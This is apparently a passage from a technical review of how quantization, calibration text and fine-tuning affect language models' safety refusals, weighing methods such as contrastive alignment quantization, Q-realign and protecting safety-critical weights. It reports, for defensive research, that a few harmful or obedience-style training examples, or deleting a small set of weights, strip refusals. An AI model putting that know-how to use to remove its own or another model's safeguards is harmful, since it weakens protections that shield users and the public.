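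Before training, the full-precision model had an ASR of 0.3%. Training on ten harmful answers raised it to 50.0% without quantization. This increase was 58% to 70% as large as the increase in the three quantized models. For the obedience set, the share was 82% to 90%. Most of the damage therefore came from training on the replies, although the quantized models ended up worse. With 100 harmful answers, the gap narrowed further for AQLM, which reached 81.9%, compared with 80.3% at full precision.

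Precision made comparatively little difference. At 8 bits, the ASRs after training on harmful answers were 75.3% for AQLM, 65.4% for LLM-QAT and 83.2% for QLoRA, only 2 to 6 points below the 4-bit results. Gemma-7B-Instruct showed the same broad pattern. At 4 bits, its ASR rose from the original 9.2% to 21–39% with benign data and 53–70% with the other two sets.

The obedience and harmful sets are harder to rank. Chen and colleagues trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) on the obedience set, five on the harmful set and one on the benign set. They also tested the obedience-trained models with a system prompt that required absolute obedience, and the other models with a milder instruction to carry out users' requests. Some figures in the paper's text also differ from its table. For example, for LLM-QAT trained on harmful answers, the text gives 83.7% and the table gives 71.2%. These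 problems don't come close to explaining a jump from under 20% to over 70%, but they undermine the paper's claim that the obedience set is more dangerous than the harmful set.

This damage would be easy to miss in a quality check. After training on 100 harmful answers, the 4-bit AQLM model scored 6.50 on MT-Bench, against the original model's 6.65, but answered 81.9% of harmful requests. Anyone using a method that includes fine-tuning therefore needs to inspect the training text. Searching it for harmful words may not be enough, since the obedience examples supposedly contain no explicit toxicity.

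The benign column also shows a sizeable loss of refusals, even though its conversations were ordinary. Measuring how much of that loss came from rounding and how much from training would require a full-precision model trained on the same conversations.

The same comparison lists an ASR of 42.4% for AWQ with all three sets, but this is the decoding-attack result repeated in every column, so it doesn't show how harmful calibration text affects AWQ. In a later comparison across bit-widths, where UltraChat is listed as the assisting data, 4-bit AWQ has an ASR of 17.4%, close to the figures for AQLM and LLM-QAT.

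### How much difference the choice of text makes

Research on other abilities gives some idea of how much calibration text can help. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) replaced the default text with a mixture of mathematics and science questions when calibrating AWQ and SparseGPT, a pruning method that adjusts the remaining weights much as GPTQ does. They measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday description.

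| Model and method | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, default text | GSM8K, reasoning text | HellaSwag, default text | HellaSwag, reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 76.8% | 36.9% | 55.0% | 71.7% | 70.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 86.7% | 74.9% | 80.1% | 75.4% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | 76.8% | 73.3% | 77.9% | 79.2% | 72.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AWQ | 86.7% | 86.6% | 84.5% | 79.6% | 54.7% |

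In the pruned models, reasoning text recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost on GSM8K. It gave no consistent benefit under AWQ, and von Rad and colleagues conclude that quantization is much less sensitive to calibration data than pruning. But the two models had lost only 3.5 and 0.1 points under AWQ, so there was little to recover. AWQ can also be very sensitive to unsuitable text, since Qwen lost 25 points on HellaSwag when the calibration set contained only reasoning problems. A set of only refusals could have similar side effects.

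He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, found clearer benefits for quantized models. Calibrating on mathematics questions instead of WikiText raised mathematics scores by 5.4 to 7.1 points under 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ, and by 4.4 to 4.5 points under two pruning methods. The relative gain was still larger for pruning (23% to 26%, against 15% to 18% for quantization) because the pruned models started from much lower scores. The gains again came with losses elsewhere. Under AWQ, Llama-3-8B's mathematics score rose from 36.5% to 41.9%, but its coding score fell from 38.7% to 35.9% and its perplexity rose from 15.9 to 18.4.

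Some of these shifts may be noise. When He and colleagues increased the number of calibration samples from 16 to 128, Llama-3-8B's coding score under AWQ fell from 46.4% to 38.7%, and Qwen2.5-7B's under GPTQ fell from 57.7% to 34.0%. More text of the same kind shouldn't hurt that much. A gain of a few points from a single calibration set should be repeated with other random samples before anyone relies on it.

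They also calibrated GPTQ on a set of commonsense questions, either alone or with answers and worked reasoning. This is roughly analogous to the choice between harmful requests alone and requests with replies. Llama-3-8B's commonsense score was 63.2% with questions alone and 68.3% with the full replies. This is a reason to include refusals as well as requests, though a refusal is far shorter and simpler than a worked answer.

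These gains are no substitute for a safety test. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found essentially no rank correlation (−0.04) between retained performance and retained safety. Their safety score is uncertain, since the automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 8 of 13 jailbreak replies. Even so, a calibration set that preserves mathematical ability could easily fail to improve refusals.

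Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, examined safety more directly, using models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. With C4, a collection of web text, as calibration data, some compressed models received lower harmfulness ratings on jailbreak prompts, but often because they tried to comply and failed, not because they refused. To check whether the web text was the cause, Yang and colleagues recalibrated GPTQ and AWQ on 1,000 worked mathematics solutions. Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by about one point. They report that the pattern of failed attempts stayed the same, but give no harmfulness ratings for the recalibrated models. The new text contained no refusals either, so the result shows only that better-matched reasoning text didn't fix the problem.

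Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for truthfulness in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and had GPT-4o expand its questions and correct answers into longer passages. They then pruned models to 50% sparsity, calibrating on 64 of these passages and 64 samples of C4. These models answered TruthfulQA slightly more truthfully than models calibrated on 128 samples of C4. Since the calibration passages came from the benchmark itself, the gain may not extend to new questions.

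Fu and colleagues also checked whether the pruned models still represented truth internally, by training simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the models' activations. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pruned with Wanda, the mixed set raised average accuracy for two kinds of classifier and lowered it for two others, each time by less than one point. Changing how many weights each layer lost raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.0 points with C4 alone. Adding relevant text therefore helped little here, but it raised perplexity under Wanda only from 11.97 to 12.06, which suggests that mixing in special text is safer than replacing the whole calibration set.

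### The missing test for GPTQ and AWQ

None of these studies calibrates GPTQ or AWQ on harmful requests paired with refusals and then measures whether the model still refuses. Chhabra and Khalili calibrated AWQ only on the Pile, a general text collection, and left the AWQ models out of their ASR results. The recalibration experiments by von Rad et al., He et al. and Yang et al. all concern other abilities or use text without refusals.

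The pruning result may apply only weakly to quantization. At 50% sparsity, the calibration text helps determine which half of the weights is removed, whereas 4-bit rounding keeps an approximation of nearly every weight. GPTQ depends more on its calibration text than AWQ does, so including refusals in that text could affect it more. In some models, GPTQ also leaves more refusals to restore. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, refused far less often after GPTQ in Kadadekar's tests.

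A useful experiment could start with that model and compare three calibration sets with the same number of tokens: ordinary text, ordinary text mixed with harmful requests, and ordinary text mixed with the same requests and the original model's refusals. It would repeat each condition with several random samples and take the test requests from a different source. It would also include harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones, to detect over-refusal. The extra calibration text is easy to produce because the original model can write the refusals, and it doesn't increase the compressed model's size or the compute needed to run it.

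## Can the quantization objective itself preserve refusals?

Better calibration text changes which inputs count most, but the quantizer still only tries to reproduce the original layers' outputs. Two groups have changed that goal. Contrastive Alignment Quantization, from November 2025, compares the quantized model with versions of the original model from before and after safety training. On a multiple-choice safety test, it recovered about half of the score that Llama-3.1-8B had lost to 4-bit rounding, but there is little evidence so far that it preserves refusals. Q-realign, from January 2026, adds a term that separates harmful requests from harmless ones inside the model. It removed about 80% of the harmful replies from a Llama-2 model, but those replies resulted from fine-tuning, not quantization.

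### A closer match is not always a better model

Lowering the reconstruction error can make a model worse even at predicting ordinary text. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) refined a 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to reduce the error further. The error fell, and more calibration text made it fall further, but perplexity rose by orders of magnitude.

Quantization can also reduce a model's general accuracy without weakening its refusals. Kaya made a copy of Qwen2.5-3B in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. Its log-likelihood on harmless replies fell by 0.27 per token, compared with 0.14 for the default 4-bit copy. After a compliant opening, the default copy gave harmful replies more often, but the MXFP4 copy's rate hardly changed (−0.7 points).

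Kadadekar found that in AWQ and GPTQ copies, the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others. This pattern was not specific to the copies that had lost refusals, so it explains at most part of the loss.

Kaya's tests with scrambled errors give some reason to think the quantization objective itself can preserve refusals. If a shift in refusals depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, a method that can choose between patterns might find one that leaves refusals unchanged without using more bits.

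### Choosing the rounding errors

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, propose a way to make that choice. They first called the method Alignment-Aware Quantization and later Contrastive Alignment Quantization. It builds on OSTQuant, one of the methods that spread out outliers with a matrix T and its inverse:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

After rounding, the two matrices no longer cancel exactly, so T determines the model's errors. For example, on a grid with a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 rounds to 0.4. With an input of 2, the product is then 0.80 instead of 0.74. If T multiplies the weight by 1.1, it becomes 0.407, which still rounds to 0.4, while the input shrinks to 1.82. The product is now 0.73, so the error is smaller and has the opposite sign.

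OSTQuant learns rotations and scalings of this kind throughout the model while the weights stay frozen. Wee and colleagues change only the loss used to learn these transformations. They calibrate on Wikipedia text alone, without harmful requests or refusals. GPTQ then rounds the transformed weights, so the last step still minimizes the ordinary reconstruction error.

The loss involves three models. The tuned model is the full-precision chat model, the pre-trained model is the same network before instruction and safety training, and the quantized model is the one being made. For each position in the calibration text, all three assign a probability to every possible next token. Wee and colleagues then pick out two subsets of the vocabulary:

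- S_top contains the 500 tokens that the tuned model considers most likely.
- S_diff contains the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the tuned and pre-trained models.

Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each subset covers less than half a percent of it. Within a subset, the method rescales each model's probabilities so that they sum to 1. It then measures how far apart two models are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

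KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)]

This is zero when p and q agree, and it becomes large when q gives very little probability to a token that p considers likely. The full loss is

L = KL(tuned, quantized) over S_top − α · KL(pre-trained, quantized) over S_diff

Minimizing the first term pulls the quantized model towards the tuned one. The second term is subtracted, so minimizing L also pushes the quantized model away from the pre-trained one, and α sets the strength of that push. The main experiments use α = 0.75.

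The reasoning is that safety training changed only some of the model's predictions, and that a damaged model tends to move back towards its pre-trained predictions. The subtraction should penalize that shift. But the difference between the two models covers everything that instruction tuning changed, including tone and formatting. On Wikipedia text, few of the 500 tokens are likely to relate to refusing.

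### A loss with no lowest point

In an appendix, Wee and colleagues state that the loss is lowest when the quantized model exactly matches the tuned one. Their argument covers the version without subsets and with α = 1. A small example, not from their paper, shows the statement is wrong.

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply. The tuned model refuses with probability 0.9, the pre-trained model with probability 0.4, and the quantized model with probability q. The example ignores the subsets, which would make no difference here because each would contain both options. Up to a constant, the loss is

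L(q) = −(0.9 − 0.4α) log q − (0.1 − 0.6α) log(1 − q)

With α = 0.1 this becomes −0.86 log q − 0.04 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.86 / 0.90, or about 0.956. The quantized model that minimizes it therefore refuses more often than the tuned model it is supposed to match. With α = 0.75 the loss is −0.6 log q + 0.35 log(1 − q). Both terms fall as q rises, and the second falls without limit as q approaches 1, so the loss has no minimum and always pushes the model towards refusing every time.

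The same happens at α = 1, the case in the appendix. The loss there is −0.75 when the quantized model matches the tuned one and −1.95 when q is 0.99, so matching does not minimize it. The proof treats the divergence from the pre-trained model as if it could not exceed its value at the tuned model, but this divergence keeps growing as the quantized model moves further from the pre-trained one. The gradient in the same appendix points to the problem. It raises a token's probability whenever the tuned model gives that token a higher probability than the pre-trained model does, even when the quantized model already matches the tuned one.

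For larger vocabularies, a minimum exists only if the tuned model gives every token more than α times its pre-trained probability. At α = 1 this is impossible unless the two models are identical, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

An ablation on Llama-3.1-8B fits this picture. Wee and colleagues varied α with the full vocabulary and with their two subsets, and measured perplexity and accuracy on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice safety test:

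| α | Perplexity, full vocabulary | SafetyBench, full vocabulary | Perplexity, with subsets | SafetyBench, with subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.35 | 58.4% | 8.28 | 58.6% |
| 0.20 | 8.42 | 58.5% | 8.31 | 58.7% |
| 0.50 | 8.86 | 59.1% | 8.40 | 58.1% |
| 0.75 | 10.68 | 59.7% | 8.41 | 60.1% |
| 1.00 | 69,031 | 55.7% | 8.43 | 59.0% |

Only difference-based filtering kept the model intact. Using the full vocabulary destroyed it, with perplexity above 69,000 at α = 1. A third version chose the tokens for the second term by their probability in the pre-trained model instead of by the difference between the models, and its perplexity reached 210,000.

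Wee and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy gradients from thousands of rare tokens. Those gradients may well contribute, but the objective also has no minimum, so the optimizer can always lower it further. Filtering reduces the number of tokens on which this can happen, but the two-token case shows that it doesn't restore a minimum. The method probably stays stable in practice because training stops after a limited number of steps and the transformations can change the model's output only through rounding errors.

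Past some point, a stronger push exaggerates whatever tuning changed instead of bringing the quantized model closer to the original. If those changes include refusing, the quantized model could refuse harmless requests too.

### How much safety the contrastive loss kept

The main experiments use W4A4. The baseline is OSTQuant with its usual loss, which amounts to the contrastive loss without the second term. The last column shows how much of the baseline's drop in SafetyBench score the contrastive method avoided.

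| Model | Full precision | OSTQuant | Contrastive method | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% | 51% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 57.1% | 57.8% | 26% |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% | 10% |

Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.6 points and the other three gained less than one point each. A fifth model, Llama-2-13B, scored between 55% and 56% in all three versions, so there was almost nothing to recover. The 73% for Llama-2-7B is based on a loss of only 1.1 points.

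Most of the improvement over crude rounding came from more accurate quantization. Plain W4A4 rounding left Llama-3.1-8B at 37.5%. OSTQuant's transformations raised it to 57.5% without a safety term, and the contrastive loss added the last 2.6 points. Wee and colleagues argue that safety and fidelity are decoupled, which seems fair when comparing good quantizers with each other but not when comparing a good one with a bad one.

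The paper's fairest test changes only the loss. In the OSTQuant framework, minimizing squared error gave Llama-3.1-8B a SafetyBench score of 57.2%, and matching the tuned model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary gave 58.0%. Adding the term that pushes the quantized model away from the pre-trained one gave 60.1%. The squared-error version had the lowest safety score even though its output error was the smallest.

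It is unclear how much of the 2.6-point gain a repeat experiment would reproduce. The main results use α = 0.75 with 500 tokens, the setting that scored best in Wee and colleagues' own sweeps on the same model and benchmark. Across the five values of α in the table above, the average with subsets is 58.9%, a gain of 1.4 points. The scores also fluctuate, with 58.1% at α = 0.5 and 60.1% at 0.75. They fluctuate similarly with the number of tokens, with 57.0% for 5 tokens, 58.4% for 10 and 57.4% for 50. Wee and colleagues describe this as consistent improvement, but two of those scores are below the 57.5% that the model reached with no second term.

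The breakdown by topic doesn't quite match their account either. They say the gains are largest for offensive content and illegal activities, the topics that safety training targets most directly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest gain was 8.4 points, on privacy and property, while offensive content gained 1.2 points and illegal activities 2.8. For Llama-2-7B, the score on illegal activities was 43.2%, below both OSTQuant's 43.4% and the original model's 47.1%.

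The bigger problem is that SafetyBench never requires the model to write a refusal. Wee and colleagues note that SafetyBench scores correlate with safe replies across models, but a gain of one or two points within a single model may not mean more refusals.

Wee and colleagues tested written replies only once, using AdvBench on Qwen2-7B. They report that the contrastive method gave the best combination of ASR and SafetyBench score among the quantized versions. The result appears as a point on a graph, and the text gives no ASR for any version, so a recovery share can't be calculated from it. Qwen2-7B also gained the least on SafetyBench, and they report no ASR for Llama-3.1-8B, which gained the most. They also don't report an over-refusal test, which this loss function needs more than most.

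General ability held up fairly well. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 65.5% over eleven tasks, compared with 65.3% under OSTQuant and 68.0% at full precision. Llama-2-7B averaged 59.1%, slightly below its 60.2% under OSTQuant. Perplexity was slightly higher than under OSTQuant for every model in the main comparison.

Quantizing Llama-2-7B with the method took about 26 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with about 22 minutes for OSTQuant. The learned transformations merge into the weights, so they don't slow down the finished model.

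As it stands, the method needs the pre-trained checkpoint, which is available for many open models but not all. The chat model must also have safety training that the checkpoint lacks. Mistral-7B's developers released its chat version without explicit safety training, so the push away from the pre-trained model contains little that is specific to safety.

Because of memory limits, Wee and colleagues tested only models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. They leave weight-only quantization for future work, but many of the 4-bit models that people run on their own computers have only their weights quantized. These models usually contain smaller errors than W4A4 ones, so the transformations would have less error to adjust, but there would also be less damage to repair.

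### Restoring refusals lost to fine-tuning

Refusals often weaken before quantization, because companies fine-tune chat models for particular jobs, and even harmless training data can make them refuse less. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of ordinary data and averaged their refusal rates over seven benchmarks. Fifteen of the sixteen resulting models refused less than before. Mathematics data lowered the average refusal rate by at most 5.6 points, while programming data lowered it by 0.3 to 64.5 points, depending on the model.

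*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step to undo this kind of damage. A company that already plans to quantize its fine-tuned model can repair it in the same pass, without going back to training.

The method starts from the model's activations. Tan and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of each request, then compared the distance between harmful and harmless requests with the spread within each group. In the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two groups were well separated in the middle and later layers. Fine-tuning drew the groups closer together, more so when the training data contained more harmful examples.

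They also generated text directly from the intermediate layers. The original model refused nearly every harmful request from about layer 20 onwards. With more harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, the refusal rate stayed below 20% even at layer 30. They measured these layer-by-layer rates with a keyword list that includes "creativity", "positivity" and "awesome coffee", so the exact values may be inaccurate.

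Q-realign tries to restore the separation in two steps. It first trains a probe for each layer of the original chat model. Each probe is a linear classifier that computes a score v·h + c from an activation h, and is trained so that the score is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. Tan and colleagues used 500 harmless instructions from Alpaca and 500 harmful ones from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, keeping a fifth of each for testing. The probes were more than 90% accurate at every layer, though some of that accuracy may reflect differences in style between the two datasets.

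The second step quantizes the fine-tuned model using OmniQuant, a PTQ method that learns two sets of parameters. One rescales and shifts the activations before rounding, and the other decides where to clip the weights. Q-realign learns these parameters with a different loss for each kind of calibration text:

- for harmless requests, the usual reconstruction error, ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²
- for harmful requests, λ · log(1 + exp(−(v·ĥ + c)))

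Here Ŵ and ĥ are the quantized weights and activations, and λ sets the weight of the safety term. If a harmful request scores −3, which the probe would classify as harmless, the logarithm is 3.05. At a score of 0 it is 0.69, and at +3 it is 0.05. Training therefore moves harmful requests to the harmful side of the boundary and then has little further effect on them. Unlike the contrastive loss, this term cannot fall below zero, so raising the scores ever further barely reduces it.

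The loss deliberately omits a reconstruction term for harmful requests because the fine-tuned model handles them badly, and without that term quantization can change its responses. The calibration set had 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, and it needed no written refusals.

Q-realign edits the model as well as compressing it, in the sense that its learned clipping can reduce large weights. By default, Tan and colleagues quantized both weights and activations to 8 bits. Rounding errors are small at that precision, so much of the effect probably comes from the clipping.

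### What Q-realign recovered

Tan and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data to damage the models. These examples made up one tenth of the Alpaca data. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that received a harmful reply, as judged by a trained classifier. It also shows each model's accuracy on the task it was fine-tuned for or, for Alpaca, on a general knowledge test. PTST, the rival method in the table, leaves out the safety prompt during fine-tuning and puts it back when the model is in use.

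| Model and fine-tuning data | Fine-tuned | With PTST | With Q-realign | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.2% | 15.0% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 56.5% | 18.7% | 12.7% | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, school mathematics | 21.5% | 6.2% | 3.5% | 27.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Alpaca | 67.1% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
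| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 60.4% | 13.7% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |

Q-realign had the lowest rate of harmful replies in every row and lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.3 points. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful replies on this test, so the recovery share in the first row is 35.6 out of 44.2 points, or 80%. The share stayed between 78% and 81% when harmful examples made up 5%, 15% or 20% of the data. These are averages over three runs.

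PTST is a strong alternative to Q-realign because it adds no computation. It only changes a prompt, yet it recovered 66% of the loss in the first row and removed most of the harmful replies with Gemma. Q-realign outperforms PTST, but by less than it outperforms the unprotected model.

Most of this evidence concerns fine-tuning on data that contained harmful examples. When Tan and colleagues used Alpaca alone, the fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to only 3.1% of requests, and Q-realign lowered that to 0.8%. Seth and colleagues measured much larger losses after harmless fine-tuning, and those would be a better test of the everyday case.

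The repair was weaker at lower precision. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the Llama-2 model in the first row gave harmful replies to 13.6% of requests, a recovery share of 69%, and its accuracy fell to 45.4%. With 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4), the harmful share was 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to chance on four-option questions. Tan and colleagues say this low harmful share is not meaningful, because the model no longer wrote coherent text. They suggest combining their loss with a better W4A4 method. OSTQuant would be one candidate, since it largely preserved general ability in the experiments on the contrastive loss.

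The results also depended on the mix of calibration text. With harmful requests alone, the model lost its language ability, because nothing in the loss preserved it. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 15.8% of replies were harmful, nearly twice the share with the default of three harmful requests to one harmless.

### Does separation inside the model mean refusal?

Q-realign assumes that restoring the separation between activations will restore refusals. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the two returned together. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they deliberately changed the separation and the model's replies changed with it.

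Kaya's results for ordinary quantization give less reason to trust internal measures. Rounding to 4 bits moved both models whose behaviour changed along their refusal directions, but it moved other copies the same way without changing their behaviour. A probe score is a different measure, which the quantizer optimizes directly, but it still needs checking against written replies. Shuffling Q-realign's weight changes within each layer, as Kaya did with rounding errors, would help show whether the restored separation causes refusals to return.

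Over-refusal is the largest gap in the evidence. Tan and colleagues report harmful replies and task accuracy, neither of which measures whether the repaired model refuses harmless questions about, say, medicines or locks. The learned parameters apply to every input, so a change that makes the model refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that look similar. The 50 harmless calibration requests protect against this only insofar as they resemble such questions.

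The experiments also don't show how well Q-realign would restore refusals that quantization itself had weakened, because the models tested had all lost their refusals in fine-tuning. Q-realign's harmful-request term could apply to that case unchanged, and the original model's probes would suit it well.

### The cost of Q-realign

Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model took about 40 minutes on one RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. On an A6000, a slower workstation card, it took 1.4 hours, and a 9-billion-parameter model took 1.9 hours. Training the probes added about ten minutes on a CPU, and the probes work for any fine-tuned version of the same chat model. Because the method handles one layer at a time, the 7-billion-parameter model needed only 7 GB of graphics memory. Tan and colleagues say that a 30-billion-parameter model would fit on the same card, but they tested none larger than 9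 billion.

Q-realign seems to need less data than many defences, but a short round of training can need even less. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 10 safety examples cut the ASR to 0% in models that had lost refusals after training on 100 harmless samples, and 50 examples were enough after training on 5,000. Q-realign used 150 harmful requests for calibration and 500 more for its probes. The comparison isn't exact, because Tan and colleagues used Q-realign on models trained on harmful data, which may be harder to repair. Q-realign's advantage in memory is clearer, because fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model took 28 GB even with a low-rank adapter.

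## Does keeping safety-critical weights at higher precision work?

Mixed precision stores the weights that matter most for refusing at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4, without changing the quantization objective. Models compressed this way refuse about as often as the originals, and sometimes far more often. But the published tests mostly kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, which gives up most of the memory savings, and none included a comparison with a random 60% to see if it would work as well.

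### A small set of weights

The idea goes back to Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024). In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, they looked for the weights that Llama-2's chat models need for refusing. They scored every weight twice, once on harmful requests with refusals and once on ordinary instructions with answers. They then selected the weights that scored highest on the harmful requests, excluding any that also scored highly on the ordinary instructions. Deleting the selected weights, less than 3% of the total, made Llama-2-7B-Chat answer nearly every harmful request. Its average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

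Excluding the shared weights was essential. When Wei and colleagues deleted all the top-scoring safety weights, including the shared ones, the refusals disappeared but accuracy also fell to about 35%.

These experiments show that the model can't refuse without certain weights. Mixed precision needs the converse, that the model will keep refusing if those weights stay exact while the others change. Wei and colleagues came closer to testing this when they froze the top safety weights and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary Alpaca examples:

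| Share of weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | ASR after 50 examples | ASR after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the weights helped after fine-tuning on 10 examples but hardly at all after 50. Fine-tuning is a harsher test than rounding because it pushes the unfrozen weights in a consistent direction, which rounding doesn't do. Still, keeping the safety weights intact was not enough to keep this model refusing.

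The list of safety-critical weights also depends on the requests used to find it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the search with ten sets of harmful requests. They divided the number of weights on all ten lists by the number on at least one, so identical lists would have an overlap of 1. With the scoring rule that Wei and colleagues preferred, the overlap was 0.28–0.46 across four models. It fell to 0.15–0.26 after they removed weights that also matter for ordinary instructions.

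Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. Their measure is strict, since a weight missing from just one of the ten lists counts as a disagreement. Ten random lists would have almost no weights in common, so the overlap they found means the lists share a core. But a list made with one set of harmful requests may leave out weights that matter for another set.

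### Two ways to score a weight

The rule that Wei and colleagues preferred is called SNIP. It multiplies a weight w by the gradient of the loss L and takes the absolute value:

SNIP score = |w · ∂L/∂w|

Here L is −log p(reply | request), and the score, averaged over the example requests, estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. Chen and colleagues use the same score to choose which weights to protect, but their formula doesn't subtract the weights that matter for general ability. By default they select the top 60%.

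Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto propose a different score in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*:

safety score = I_safe − β · I_gen

Each importance score I is the squared gradient, (∂L/∂w)², averaged over 128 examples. I_safe is computed on examples from AdvBench, and I_gen on examples from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. The number β sets how heavily general importance counts against a weight, and the main experiments use β = 1.

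The two scores can disagree, as with these invented weights:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Gradient on harmful requests | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gradient on ordinary instructions | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| SNIP score | 0.092 | 0.024 |
| Squared-gradient score, β = 1 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

SNIP would protect A first, and the squared-gradient score would protect B first. On a grid with a step of 0.1, A rounds to 0.5 and B rounds to 0, so both have an error of 0.04. That error changes the safety loss by about 0.008 for A and 0.024 for B, so B is the better weight to protect. SNIP ranks A higher because deleting A would change its value by 0.46, but rounding on this grid never moves a weight that far. In principle, then, SNIP suits choosing which weights to exempt from pruning, and squared gradients suit choosing which to exempt from rounding.

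The subtraction is harder to justify. If B's gradient on ordinary instructions were 0.7, its score would be 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13, and A would rank above it even though rounding B would still do more damage to refusals. Wei and colleagues reasonably excluded shared weights because they wanted to remove refusals without harming anything else. But when the goal is to choose which weights to keep exact, there is more reason to keep a weight that matters for both refusals and ordinary instructions.

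The squared-gradient score may also pick out weights that aren't specific to refusing. Squaring discards the gradient's sign, so a high score shows only that a weight affects the probability of the reply, and the paper doesn't specify whether the AdvBench replies in its loss are refusals or compliant answers. The final ranking also adds a fairness score, computed from pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, so some weights may be protected for fairness rather than refusal.

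### What protection did to refusals

Al Hakim and colleagues applied their method to AWQ, keeping the top 60% of weights at 16 bits. They tested the models on three sets of harmful requests, Do-Not-Answer, HEx-PHI and MultiJail. For each of the 300 requests in HEx-PHI, the model writes replies under 49 sampling settings, and a classifier judges the one that looks most harmful. MultiJail has 315 harmful requests in each language, and a judge model labels each reply safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsensical or irrelevant).

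Each cell below gives results, in percent, for the original model, the plain AWQ copy and the protected copy, in that order.

| Test | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer, ASR | 5.4 / 8.0 / 6.6 | 6.1 / 6.0 / 4.3 | 3.2 / 3.6 / 3.3 |
| HEx-PHI, ASR | 9.3 / 8.7 / 9.3 | 9.7 / 9.0 / 7.3 | 12.7 / 14.0 / 10.0 |
| MultiJail in English, safe replies | 92.9 / 93.7 / 92.5 | 83.3 / 80.6 / 90.3 | 87.1 / 87.7 / 88.6 |
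| MultiJail in Korean, safe replies | 50.9 / 45.3 / 54.5 | 15.2 / 9.6 / 66.1 | 81.3 / 80.2 / 90.1 |
| MultiJail in Arabic, safe replies | 57.1 / 56.0 / 62.4 | 31.9 / 24.7 / 89.1 | 81.4 / 77.6 / 89.1 |

There was little safety to restore on the two ASR tests. The largest loss was Gemma's 2.6 points on Do-Not-Answer, of which protection recovered 1.4, or 56%. That recovery is about 13 replies out of 939, and the AWQ copy's ASR had a standard deviation of 1.0 point across three runs. On HEx-PHI, only Qwen became less safe under AWQ, by four requests out of 300. In a single test with GPTQ, also on Qwen, protection lowered HEx-PHI ASR from 15.0% to 13.7%, compared with 12.7% for the original model. This is a recovery of 57%, but it also amounts to only four requests.

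Al Hakim and colleagues also compared their score with SNIP on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 60%, 40% or 20% of the weights at 16 bits. The last two rows give the extremes for comparison:

| Share kept at 16 bits | Do-Not-Answer ASR, squared gradient | Do-Not-Answer ASR, SNIP | HEx-PHI ASR, squared gradient | HEx-PHI ASR, SNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
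| 20% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| None (plain AWQ) | 6.0% | 6.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| All (original) | 6.1% | 6.1% | 9.7% | 9.7% |

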